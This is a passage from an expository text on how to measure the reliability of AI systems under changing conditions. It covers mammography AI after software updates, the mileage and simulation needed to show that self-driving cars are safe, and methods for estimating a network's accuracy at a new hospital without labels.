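Clinics should expect such changes. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 British machines. There were seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%, and the dose affects how grainy the images are. Manufacturers' notes on updates are sometimes incomplete, and a clinic sometimes can't reverse an update that harms the AI's performance.

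About 200 mammograms are enough to detect a jump like Aberdeen's, and a site that screens 250 women a week could collect them within a week of the update. If the AI normally flags 10% of women, it should flag about 20 in 200, and more than 30 would be unusual. If the rate rose to 25%, it would flag about 50.

Finding out whether the AI misses more cancers takes much longer, because a group of 200 women usually includes only one or two with the disease. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The same site would need about a year to do that many.

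Clinics could test how a software update would affect the AI before installing it if they stored the raw data from their machines, but most keep only the processed images that radiologists look at. The manufacturer could process the same old mammograms with both the current and new software, and the clinic could compare the AI's scores. Any difference would have to come from the software, because the raw data would be the same. If the archive included 200 known cancers, the clinic could also check whether the AI still caught them.

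This comparison would take some storage and a few hours of computing, and one group could do it for every clinic with the same model and settings. It would not cover a new detector or a different X-ray dose, which change the raw data. After such a change, a clinic could run the AI silently on the first few hundred women and compare its call-back rate with the human readers' rate.

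## How many miles or simulated tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Several in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have the disease, so a screening site can measure in about a year how many cancers its AI misses. Road deaths are much rarer, at about one for every 90 million miles Americans drive. To show that its cars kill fewer people, a company therefore needs either an enormous amount of driving or tests that give the same information sooner.

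### What a clean record can show

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of λ per mile, and the failures are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for small λ is about e^(−λn). If λ is 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

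*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

The figure has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which requires 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which requires 294 million miles, though the first half of the year usually has fewer deaths per mile than the second. The figure varies more between states than between years. Arizona's rate of 1.50 requires 200 million miles, and Massachusetts' rate of 0.57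 requires 526 million.

If a fleet has had one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two deaths it becomes 6.3. A fleet with one death would need about 430 million miles to show that its rate was below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks never drives 275 million miles with one version. It can pool the miles of many versions, but then it has to argue that the latest one is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

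### Why showing an improvement takes more driving

A clean record is the best case. Any large fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash, and its owner then has to show that it has fewer deaths than human drivers would have had, by more than chance could explain. If human drivers have a rate λ₀ and the cars have a lower rate λ₁, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

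The two constants set the test at 95% confidence and give it an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the miles needed. The first two rows below are RAND's examples, and the third applies the same formula.

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with the cars |
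|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | about 2,350 | about 2,230 |
| 20% | 11 billion | 124 | 99 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 12 | 6 |

In the middle row, a fleet with 99 expected deaths could easily have 89 or 109 by chance. The gap of 25 deaths between the fleet and human drivers is only about two and a half times that random variation. In a shorter test, the gap would be smaller relative to the random variation.

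Waymo's cars had driven a little over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Quartz (2026). At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. If Waymo reaches its goal of making its fleet five times as large, it would take about 11 years.

Kalra and Paddock mention that answering a different question could take fewer miles. A regulator might ask only for evidence that the cars are not much worse than human drivers. If the cars are 20% better, ruling out that they are 20% worse takes about 2.8 billion miles by the same formula, a quarter of the distance needed to show that they are better at all.

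Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they are a more practical measure. RAND calculated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries, and Waymo has already driven more than that.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The percentages below are Waymo's, for miles driven up to June 2026. The counts are derived from those percentages and the number of crashes Waymo calculates it avoided.

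| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. The 95% figure is based on only three crashes, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

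Waymo's own staff do the analysis, using crash reports that NHTSA requires. They publish the data for others to check and have described their methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They found 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. This method doesn't require estimating how many crashes people fail to report,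 but it depends on the researchers' judgment and on Waymo's own mileage figures. No other company publishes enough mileage for the same comparison.

The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. In one, the city has Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes (90%), but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix. IIHS also counted minor crashes, and it compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, where streets may be easier to drive than San Francisco's. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences in police reporting may also contribute. Both analyses find that Waymo crashes less, but the size of the benefit in one city evidently depends a good deal on which drivers the cars are compared with.

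Critics raise several other objections.

- **The human average is a low bar.** It includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". It also includes old cars with fewer safety features, though an insurance study of 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human drivers of recent models.
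- **Many of the cars are empty.** Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, so fewer people could be hurt. This can't explain most of the benefit, because Waymo's figures include people outside the car, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat.
- **People under-report injuries.** Waymo raises the human rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.
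- **The conditions are limited.** The record covers city streets with little or no snow, and it excludes freeways.

The last objection matters most for finding the conditions in which a car fails, because no amount of driving on city streets in Phoenix can show how it behaves at a closed freeway lane. The other objections could change the size of the average benefit somewhat, but the benefit is so large that none of them is likely to eliminate it.

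### How a good average can hide a bad condition

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car encounters a closed lane once in every 10,000 freeway miles, and its maker wants to show that it wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes. By the 3/n rule, the car has to handle 3,000 closures without a mistake, which takes 30 million freeway miles at that rate.

Even that is optimistic, because a fleet's encounters with the same closure aren't independent. If 30 cars pass each closure, 30 million miles include only 100 different closures, and the fleet would have to drive 900 million miles to encounter 3,000 different ones.

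Now suppose the car is ten times worse than the maker hoped and enters one closed lane in 100, or one per million freeway miles. If one entry in 100 injures someone, the fault causes one injury crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's average on city streets is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. A fault of this size would raise an average like Waymo's to 0.68. Nobody could detect the fault in the crash statistics, even though a fleet driving five million freeway miles a week would enter five closed lanes in that time.

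Crash statistics also leave out failures that happen to end without a crash, and so count those miles as successful. Examples include Waymo cars entering closed lanes in the fall of 2026 and a car passing a stopped school bus while no child is crossing.

When there are enough crashes, the average can be broken down to give some information about different conditions. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the car in front, so most of these rear-end crashes are probably people hitting a Waymo. Breaking the record down by rarer conditions soon produces groups with no crashes.

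Almost all of the 30 million miles in the example are on open road and provide no evidence about how the car handles closed lanes. A maker can skip those miles by testing the car only on lane closures, on a track or in simulation. These tests give the failure rate per closure, and multiplying that by the number of closures per mile gives the failure rate per mile.

### Sampling dangerous scenes more often

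Importance sampling extends this idea to a whole mixture of scenes. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real driving, and let F(x) be 1 if the car fails in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all scenes. Engineers choose a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenes are more common, and draw n test scenes from it. They then estimate the real failure rate as

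(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Weighting each failure by p/q corrects for the test's unnatural mix of scenes. If the test makes a scene 1,000 times as common as it naturally is, a failure in that scene counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose that one scene in 10,000 involves a car cutting in sharply, and that the system crashes in 1% of those scenes and in no others. The true rate is one crash per million scenes. Engineers who sampled scenes as they occur would need about 50 million to see 50 crashes. If they instead make half of the test scenes sharp cut-ins, each cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 test scenes they see about 50 crashes, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, which is again one per million. They get the same precision with 1/5,000 of the scenes.

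The method works only as well as its two distributions. If sharp cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers think, the crash rate is also three times their estimate. They could discover this error from recordings of ordinary traffic. Not knowing which scenes are dangerous is a worse problem.

Suppose the system also fails in half of all police traffic breaks, which make up one scene in 100,000. That adds five crashes per million scenes, so the true rate is six per million. But the engineers classed traffic breaks as ordinary scenes, and ordinary scenes now make up only half of the test. In 10,000 test scenes, the chance that a traffic break appears and causes a crash is about 2.5%. The other 97.5% of the time, the engineers get an estimate near one per million that looks precise. The formula is still correct on average, because the rare test that includes such a crash gives an estimate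 that is far too high, but this doesn't help engineers who run the test only once.

A simulated drive in traffic involves many road users, each making a new choice several times a second. The drive's weight is the product of the p/q ratios for every choice the test altered. After hundreds of altered choices, a few drives have huge weights and the rest barely affect the estimate, so it becomes unstable.

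In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to do something dangerous, such as cutting in, only when it could cause a crash. The training used only data from those moments, hence "dense" in the title. Because the simulated drivers rarely depart from normal behavior, few ratios differ from 1 and the weights stay manageable. The team tested an automated car on physical tracks with virtual traffic around it, and found that the method could evaluate the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving could.

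With those speed-ups, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. These figures are only illustrative, because the speed-up depends on the car and the kinds of crash. The method finds dangerous behavior by other drivers only within the range the simulation allows. For example, a simulation without traffic breaks would never produce one, however its drivers were trained.

### Do simulated failures match real ones?

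Engineers used to build most simulated streets by hand. Newer simulators are generative networks trained on recordings, and they can produce the sensor data a car would receive as a scene unfolds. Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced one called GAIA-2 in March 2025. It generates video for several camera views at once and lets engineers set the weather, the place and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo presented its World Model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates both camera images and laser-scanner data. Waymo's examples included events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

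These simulators make it easier to test the whole system, from sensor data to steering. They also introduce a domain shift, because the car's networks may react differently to a generated image than to a real one. A simulated pedestrian may be easier to detect than a real one in the same place, or simulated drivers may brake for others more readily than real drivers do. A simulator trained only on a company's own recordings could have the same gaps as the car's training data, which is presumably one reason to start from a model trained on more varied video.

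Engineers can check a simulator by recreating real events in it. If the car braked late in 40 recorded encounters, it should brake late in most of the simulated copies too. They can also test the real car on a track in some of the scenes where the simulated car failed. If the real car fails the same way in all 30 of 30 staged scenes, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than 10% of the simulated failures are false.

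False passes are more dangerous and much harder to find. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 scenes passed in simulation would fail in reality, engineers would need 3,000 real tests of scenes that passed. Simulation therefore can't completely remove the need for many real tests. It can reveal a fault quickly and cheaply, but finding no fault is good evidence of safety only if there is good evidence that the simulator would have reproduced one.

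An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of real tests needed. Engineers run the same scenes in reality and in simulation, measure how far off the simulated results are, and use that to correct the average of a much larger set of simulated runs. If the correlation between real and simulated results is ρ, the number of real tests needed can fall to 1 − ρ² of the original, which is about a fifth for a correlation of 0.9 and three-quarters for 0.5. But measuring the correlation requires many real failures, and when failures are rare, it takes many real tests to collect them.

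Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system avoids the mistakes that people make. But human crashes include few situations that people handle easily and software doesn't, so these simulations can't show how often the system would cause a new kind of crash.

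### The cost of waiting for proof

If automated cars are already safer than human drivers, waiting for more evidence before allowing them leads to deaths they could have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study, Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the hundreds of scenarios they modeled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over the following decades. Waymo cites this result on its safety page as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

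The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, makes a similar argument. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, objects in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. According to Smart Cities Dive, he would judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video".

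The RAND study assumes that the cars are known to be 10% safer. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula in Kalra's earlier study. So a policy of allowing slightly safer cars would, in practice, allow cars that might be slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. That could still be the right choice, particularly if the cars improve with use, but the expected number of lives saved would be smaller and less certain. Waymo's case is stronger because its reduction in injuries is much larger than 10%.

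The harm from delay also depends on the size of the fleet. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers at the national rate would cause roughly two deaths over that distance, so stopping the service for a year would lead to very few extra deaths. If people drove the same miles instead, there would be about 600 more injury crashes, some 40 of them serious. If such cars did a tenth of all American driving and halved the death rate on those miles, each year of delay would lead to about 1,800 extra deaths.

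Public reaction to a crash could also lead to deaths by delaying the technology. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, one involving an Uber test car in 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi, reduced confidence and shut down both programs. A company that deploys early and has a shocking failure may delay the technology for longer than careful testing would have.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that reducing total harm isn't enough, because the cars could shift risk onto people such as pedestrians. Waymo's record is reassuring about pedestrians as a group, with 93% fewer injury crashes. But it doesn't show whether risk has shifted onto smaller groups exposed to the car's particular faults, such as road workers behind a line of cones or children getting off a bus, because crashes involving them are too small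 a part of the total to affect it.

Those groups can usually suspend part of a service and keep the rest running. Waymo's injury record comes entirely from city streets, so it gives no reason to keep the cars on freeways while engineers work on how they handle closed lanes. Taking the cars off freeways has a downside, since some passengers will drive themselves instead, but nobody can calculate its size until the company has enough freeway miles to compare. Testing 3,000 varied closures on a track and in simulation would delay only the freeway service.

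## Predicting accuracy in a new place before any answers are known

A company bringing self-driving cars to a new city can record millions of images there in a week, and a hospital considering a diagnostic network has years of stored scans. But neither can measure how often a network would be wrong on these images without the correct answers, which researchers call labels. Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate a network's accuracy in a new place from unlabeled data alone. Their methods work well for some kinds of domain shift, but no method can work for all of them.

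### Five Dutch hospitals

Much of this research uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make the cells visible, and the resulting colors differ between hospitals. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of domain shifts that occur in practice, has about 450,000 small square patches from 50 slides, ten per hospital. The network predicts whether the center of a patch contains tumor. It does in half the patches, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

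The benchmark's developers trained the same network ten times on patches from three of the hospitals. It averaged 93.2% accuracy on other patches from those hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, whose patches looked the most different. Harder slides can't fully explain the low accuracy at the fifth hospital, because when the team moved one of its ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

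These results are from 2020, but networks trained from scratch still have the same weakness. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues trained one such network. Its accuracy was 96.6% on familiar data, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unfamiliar hospitals.

Pretrained pathology models do better. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve of them on four collections of tissue images, including one related to Camelyon17. It kept whole groups of similar images out of training, so that the test images were unlike the training images. The AUC of the better models fell by about 0.07 on average, while some smaller or older models lost up to 0.36. Models with more than about 600 million weights were no more robust than medium-sized ones.

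Such models still encode where a slide came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the medical center could be predicted from the internal values of nine of ten tested models with 93% to 99% accuracy. These figures come from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which also found that when classifiers built on the models confused one type of cancer with another, the cause was often that the image resembled others from the same center. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes an attempt to remove information about the center from ten models, using a benchmark with images from 34 centers.

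### A straight line between old and new accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data. For many kinds of shift between the two, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Changing a model's design, training it for longer or giving it less of the same training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

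The line is straight only on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a bell curve, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

For example, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for a popular set of small photos of animals and vehicles and a newer set that researchers collected by nearly the same procedure. A model that is 95% accurate on the old photos should therefore be about 88% accurate on the new ones, and one that is 90% accurate on the old photos should fall to about 81%.

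When the line holds, a developer can choose the model that scored best in the old place and expect it to be the best in the new place too. But estimating a and b requires labels from the new place, which a hospital in this position does not have.

Camelyon17 is an exception to this pattern. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs, and altering the training images more heavily only reduced it. One possible reason is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so hundreds of thousands of patches contain much less variety than you would expect from their number.

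Models that score higher where they were trained can even score lower in a new place, and Baek and colleagues cite studies that found this negative correlation. A shortcut could cause it, because a model that relies on the shortcut more will score higher in the original place and lower elsewhere. A hospital that picked the model with the best published score would then be picking one of the worst for its own patients.

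### Agreement between networks

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels from the new place. Two networks agree on an image when they give the same answer, whether or not it is right, so anyone can count agreements on unlabeled images. When accuracy followed a straight line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, with nearly the same a and b. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

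1. Run several networks on the old and new images, and calculate how often each pair agrees on each set.
2. Fit a line to these figures to get a and b.
3. Put the chosen network's accuracy on the old data into the formula above.

A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different stages of its training, though this gave slightly less accurate estimates. The team could not explain why agreement and accuracy follow the same line. The pattern held only for neural networks, not for the older kinds of model they tried.

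If the agreement figures don't fall on a line, as happens on Camelyon17, the accuracies probably don't either, and the estimate is unreliable. This would warn a hospital not to trust the estimate, but the hospital still wouldn't know how accurate the network was. Agreement can also mislead if all the networks learned the same shortcut.

### A threshold on confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs only one network. Suppose the network is 90% accurate on labeled data from the old hospital. The developer finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, to match the 10% error rate. If 25% of cases at the new hospital fall below the same level, the method predicts 75% accuracy there.

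Some low-confidence answers are right and some high-confidence answers are wrong, but the method's prediction is still correct if these two groups are the same size, because they cancel out. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 cases at the new hospital have low confidence, and the network gets 60 of them right. If it also gets 60 of the high-confidence cases wrong, its accuracy is exactly 75%, as the method predicts. If a new scanner causes 200 confident errors instead of 60, the true accuracy is 61%, but the method still predicts 75%, so it misses silent failures like these.

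Baek and colleagues compared the methods on many networks. The table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimate, in percentage points. The last column shows the error from using the network's average confidence as the estimate.

| New data | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photos | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Later satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
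| Wildlife cameras at new sites | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

An accuracy estimate that is off by 12 points on average is of little use to a hospital. If the estimate is 82%, the true accuracy could easily be 70% or 94%, which would lead to opposite decisions about buying the software.

Garg and colleagues also tested their method on kinds of object missing from the training data, such as new breeds shown to a network that learned "dog" from other breeds. Their best version had average errors of 7 to 18 points. They proved that the method is exact in a simple model where only a shortcut's reliability changes. But it overestimates accuracy if the genuine signs are also weaker in the new place. That could happen with a network trained on advanced disease and then used for screening, where most disease is early-stage.

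### Why no method can work for every shift

In the notation used earlier for a new place, the accuracy of a network f there is

Σ P*(x) × P*(y = f(x) | x),

which is how common each input is, multiplied by the chance that the network's answer to it is correct, added up over all inputs. Unlabeled images provide the first factor but not the second. Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, the accuracy can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible P*(y|x).

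Two hospitals could have identical images but different correct answers. The network's confidence, its agreement with other networks, and each image's distance from the training data would be the same at both. Any method that uses only such quantities must therefore give both hospitals the same accuracy estimate. If the true accuracies are 90% and 60%, that estimate is wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of them. More images or a better analysis wouldn't help, because both hospitals would still get the same result.

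Two such hospitals sound contrived, but ordinary explanations for a change can produce the same problem. Suppose a network flags every X-ray that shows a certain kind of shadow. At the old hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The shadow appears in 80 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so the network is right 89% of the time. At the new hospital, 310 of 1,000 X-rays show the shadow. At least three explanations fit:

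- **Prevalence shift.** More patients are ill, but the disease looks the same as before.
- **Covariate shift.** More patients have the shadow, but it carries the same risk of illness as before.
- **A scanner problem.** The new scanner produces the shadow in some healthy patients.

| Explanation | Ill patients per 1,000 | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | 300 | 87% | 77% |
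| Covariate shift | 163 | 82% | 47% |
| Scanner problem | 100 | 75% | 26% |

If the hospital knew which of the first two explanations was correct, it could calculate the accuracy without new labels by reweighting the old cases. Under covariate shift, each old case with a shadow would count 310/170 times and each case without one 690/830 times. Under prevalence shift, each ill patient would count three times and each healthy patient 700/900 times. Each calculation gives the wrong answer if the other explanation is true.

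Real X-rays contain more information than one shadow, so an analyst might find traces of a new scanner in them. But concluding that the scanner caused the extra shadows would still require an assumption. The hospital's purchasing records could be more useful than the images. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related problem, and recommends collecting labels in the new place whenever the stated assumptions don't determine the answer.

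### Which assumptions are plausible

Covariate shift is often a reasonable assumption for detecting objects on the road, since weather and light rarely change the right label. But reweighting also requires that the old data include images like the new ones. If a company has a few rainy recordings from Phoenix, it can give them more weight to estimate accuracy in a wetter city, though the estimate will be imprecise. If it has no recordings with snow, reweighting can't estimate accuracy in snow.

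The assumption is weaker for predicting what people will do. If drivers in one city rarely give way, the same scene will end differently there. But these predictions are easier to check than readings of scans, because the car's sensors record what the other driver did a few seconds later. A company can therefore send a few cars with human drivers to a new city and score its system's predictions without paying anyone to label them. Missed objects are harder to score this way, because an object that no sensor detected leaves no record.

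In medicine, prevalence shift is plausible when two hospitals use the same equipment and differ mainly in the share of their patients who are ill. It is less plausible when one is a referral hospital, because its patients may have more advanced disease that looks different on a scan. Labels can also mean different things at different hospitals, as with the looser definition of pneumonia at Mount Sinai.

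Reweighting doesn't solve the problem in Camelyon17. Half the patches contain tumor at every hospital, so prevalence didn't change. A pathologist can read all the stains, so the relation between image and answer is probably the same too. But if the training data contain few patches colored like those of the fifth hospital, there is almost nothing to reweight. It works better to assume that the hospitals differ mainly in staining. *WILDS* cites earlier research that found this, and that also found that varying the stain colors during training could close the gap on a version of these slides.

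The best way to make a network more robust also depends on the kind of shift. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models using 19 methods. They tested the models on conditions that were rare in the training data, absent from it, or linked to the right answer only there. Pretraining and more varied training images often helped, but no method was best for every dataset and shift.

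### Detecting that a model has become worse

A hospital that already uses a network may only need to know whether the network's accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues try to detect this without labels by looking for unusual disagreement between variants of a model. Unlike a simple check of whether the images look different, their method is meant to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy.

The team trains the network's last layer to produce a range of plausible outputs for each input, from which they can draw many slightly different sets of answers. They then take many random samples of held-back data from the old setting and record, for each sample, the highest rate at which any set of answers disagrees with the main network's. Once the network is in use, they calculate the same rate for each new batch of cases, and an alarm goes off if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded rates. The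 hospital doesn't need to keep the original training data, which may contain private records.

With that setting, about one batch in 20 causes a false alarm even if nothing has changed. A hospital that checks weekly would therefore get two or three false alarms a year. The team tested the method on Camelyon17, data from heart patients at different hospitals, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. It detected harmful shifts about as well as other methods and raised few false alarms when shifts were harmless.

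The proof that the method distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones relies on assumptions about the shift, which the impossibility argument shows are unavoidable. For example, the COVID-19 model trained before vaccines existed could get worse without any rise in disagreement if patients' records still looked much the same. The variants also share all the earlier layers of the network, so none of them will detect a change in the images that those layers miss. An alarm is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model still works.

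### Calculating accuracy from the frequency of conditions

If developers already know how often a network fails under each condition, they need to find out only how common those conditions are in the new place. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, do this with a detector for shifted images. If a share p of the images is shifted, then

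accuracy = p × (accuracy on shifted images) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on normal images).

The detector makes mistakes, so the share of images it flags has to be corrected to get p, the share that are shifted. If the detector flags a share t of all images, a share S of the shifted ones and a share F of the normal ones, then p = (t − F)/(S − F).

Suppose a network is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of blurred ones, and the detector flags 90% of blurred images and 10% of clear ones. If it flags 18% of images at a new clinic, the share of blurred images, p, is (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10%, and the network's accuracy should be 92.5%. But the detector may work differently at the new clinic. If it still flags 90% of blurred images there but wrongly flags 15% of clear ones, only 4% of the images are really blurred.

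Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' estimates were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points in simulated use on five datasets. The researchers also assign a cost to each outcome, using the example of a network that outlines growths in bowel images. In the invented clinic above, there would be about 75 errors in 1,000 images. If a doctor checked the 180 flagged images and corrected every mistake, about 43 errors would remain. The clinic can then decide whether avoiding one error is worth roughly six checks.

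This approach suits driving well because a company can use years of weather records to find out how often a city has fog before sending any cars there. The company must still have measured its error rate in fog elsewhere, and it must assume that fog in the new city is similar. Like importance sampling, the calculation can miss conditions that nobody listed.

### What a few hundred local labels add

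Using labels from the new place avoids most of these assumptions. If a network is 70% accurate at a hospital, testing it on 300 randomly chosen images from there with correct labels will measure that accuracy to within about 5 points, by the same formula as for the sepsis alerts.

Each average error in the earlier table can be converted into the number of labeled images that would estimate accuracy equally well. At 70% accuracy, a random sample of about 10 labeled images has an average error of 12 points, the same as the confidence threshold method on Camelyon17. Matching the agreement method's 5.5 points there would take about 45 labels. For the satellite images, matching the agreement method's 1.3 points would take about 800. Label-free estimates can therefore save a lot of work when their assumptions hold, but at the new hospital in Camelyon17, a pathologist could have labeled enough images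 in an afternoon to get a more accurate estimate.

The labeled images need to come from many patients. Suppose a hospital labels ten patches from each of 30 slides, and errors within a slide have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 patches then give only as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 81, independent patches. Some measures also need more labels than others. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that in a typical case, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) needed about 1,000 images for a 95% interval five points wide, and AUC needed more.

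Hospitals can also combine a few labels with the network's answers on their other images. To estimate how common tumors are, for example, they take the network's average prediction on the unlabeled images and add its average error on the labeled ones. Vadlamani and colleagues tried this on Camelyon17, where the network put the share of patches with tumor at 34% when it was 50%. They used 100 labels to adapt the network to the new hospitals, then used the same labels to correct its estimate. The resulting interval was about a fifth narrower than the one from the labels alone. Matching that precision without the network would have taken about 160 labels.

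The same approach can measure a classifier's performance as well as the frequency of a disease. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that a further correction is needed if the labeled cases differ from the unlabeled ones. A hospital would need this correction if its only labeled cases were ones that doctors had double-checked, since those are probably harder than average.

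A hospital that only has to decide whether to accept a network may need very few labeled cases. Suppose it requires 90% accuracy and the network's true accuracy there is 70%. Out of 50 randomly chosen cases from different patients, the network would get about 35 right, and its chance of getting 45 or more right is well below 1%. If the network's true accuracy is 95%, the hospital would need more cases, around 200, to have a good chance of showing that it is above 90%.

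## What regulators require to be known before approval

A few hundred labeled cases can show how well a network works at a particular hospital, and a few thousand varied tests can show how a car handles closed lanes. The law determines whether anyone has to do this testing before people depend on the system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, while American makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. A program that drives a taxi therefore needs no federal authorization in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does have to authorize medical devices before they go on sale, including programs that look for tumors in mammograms.

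### The state of the rules in December 2026

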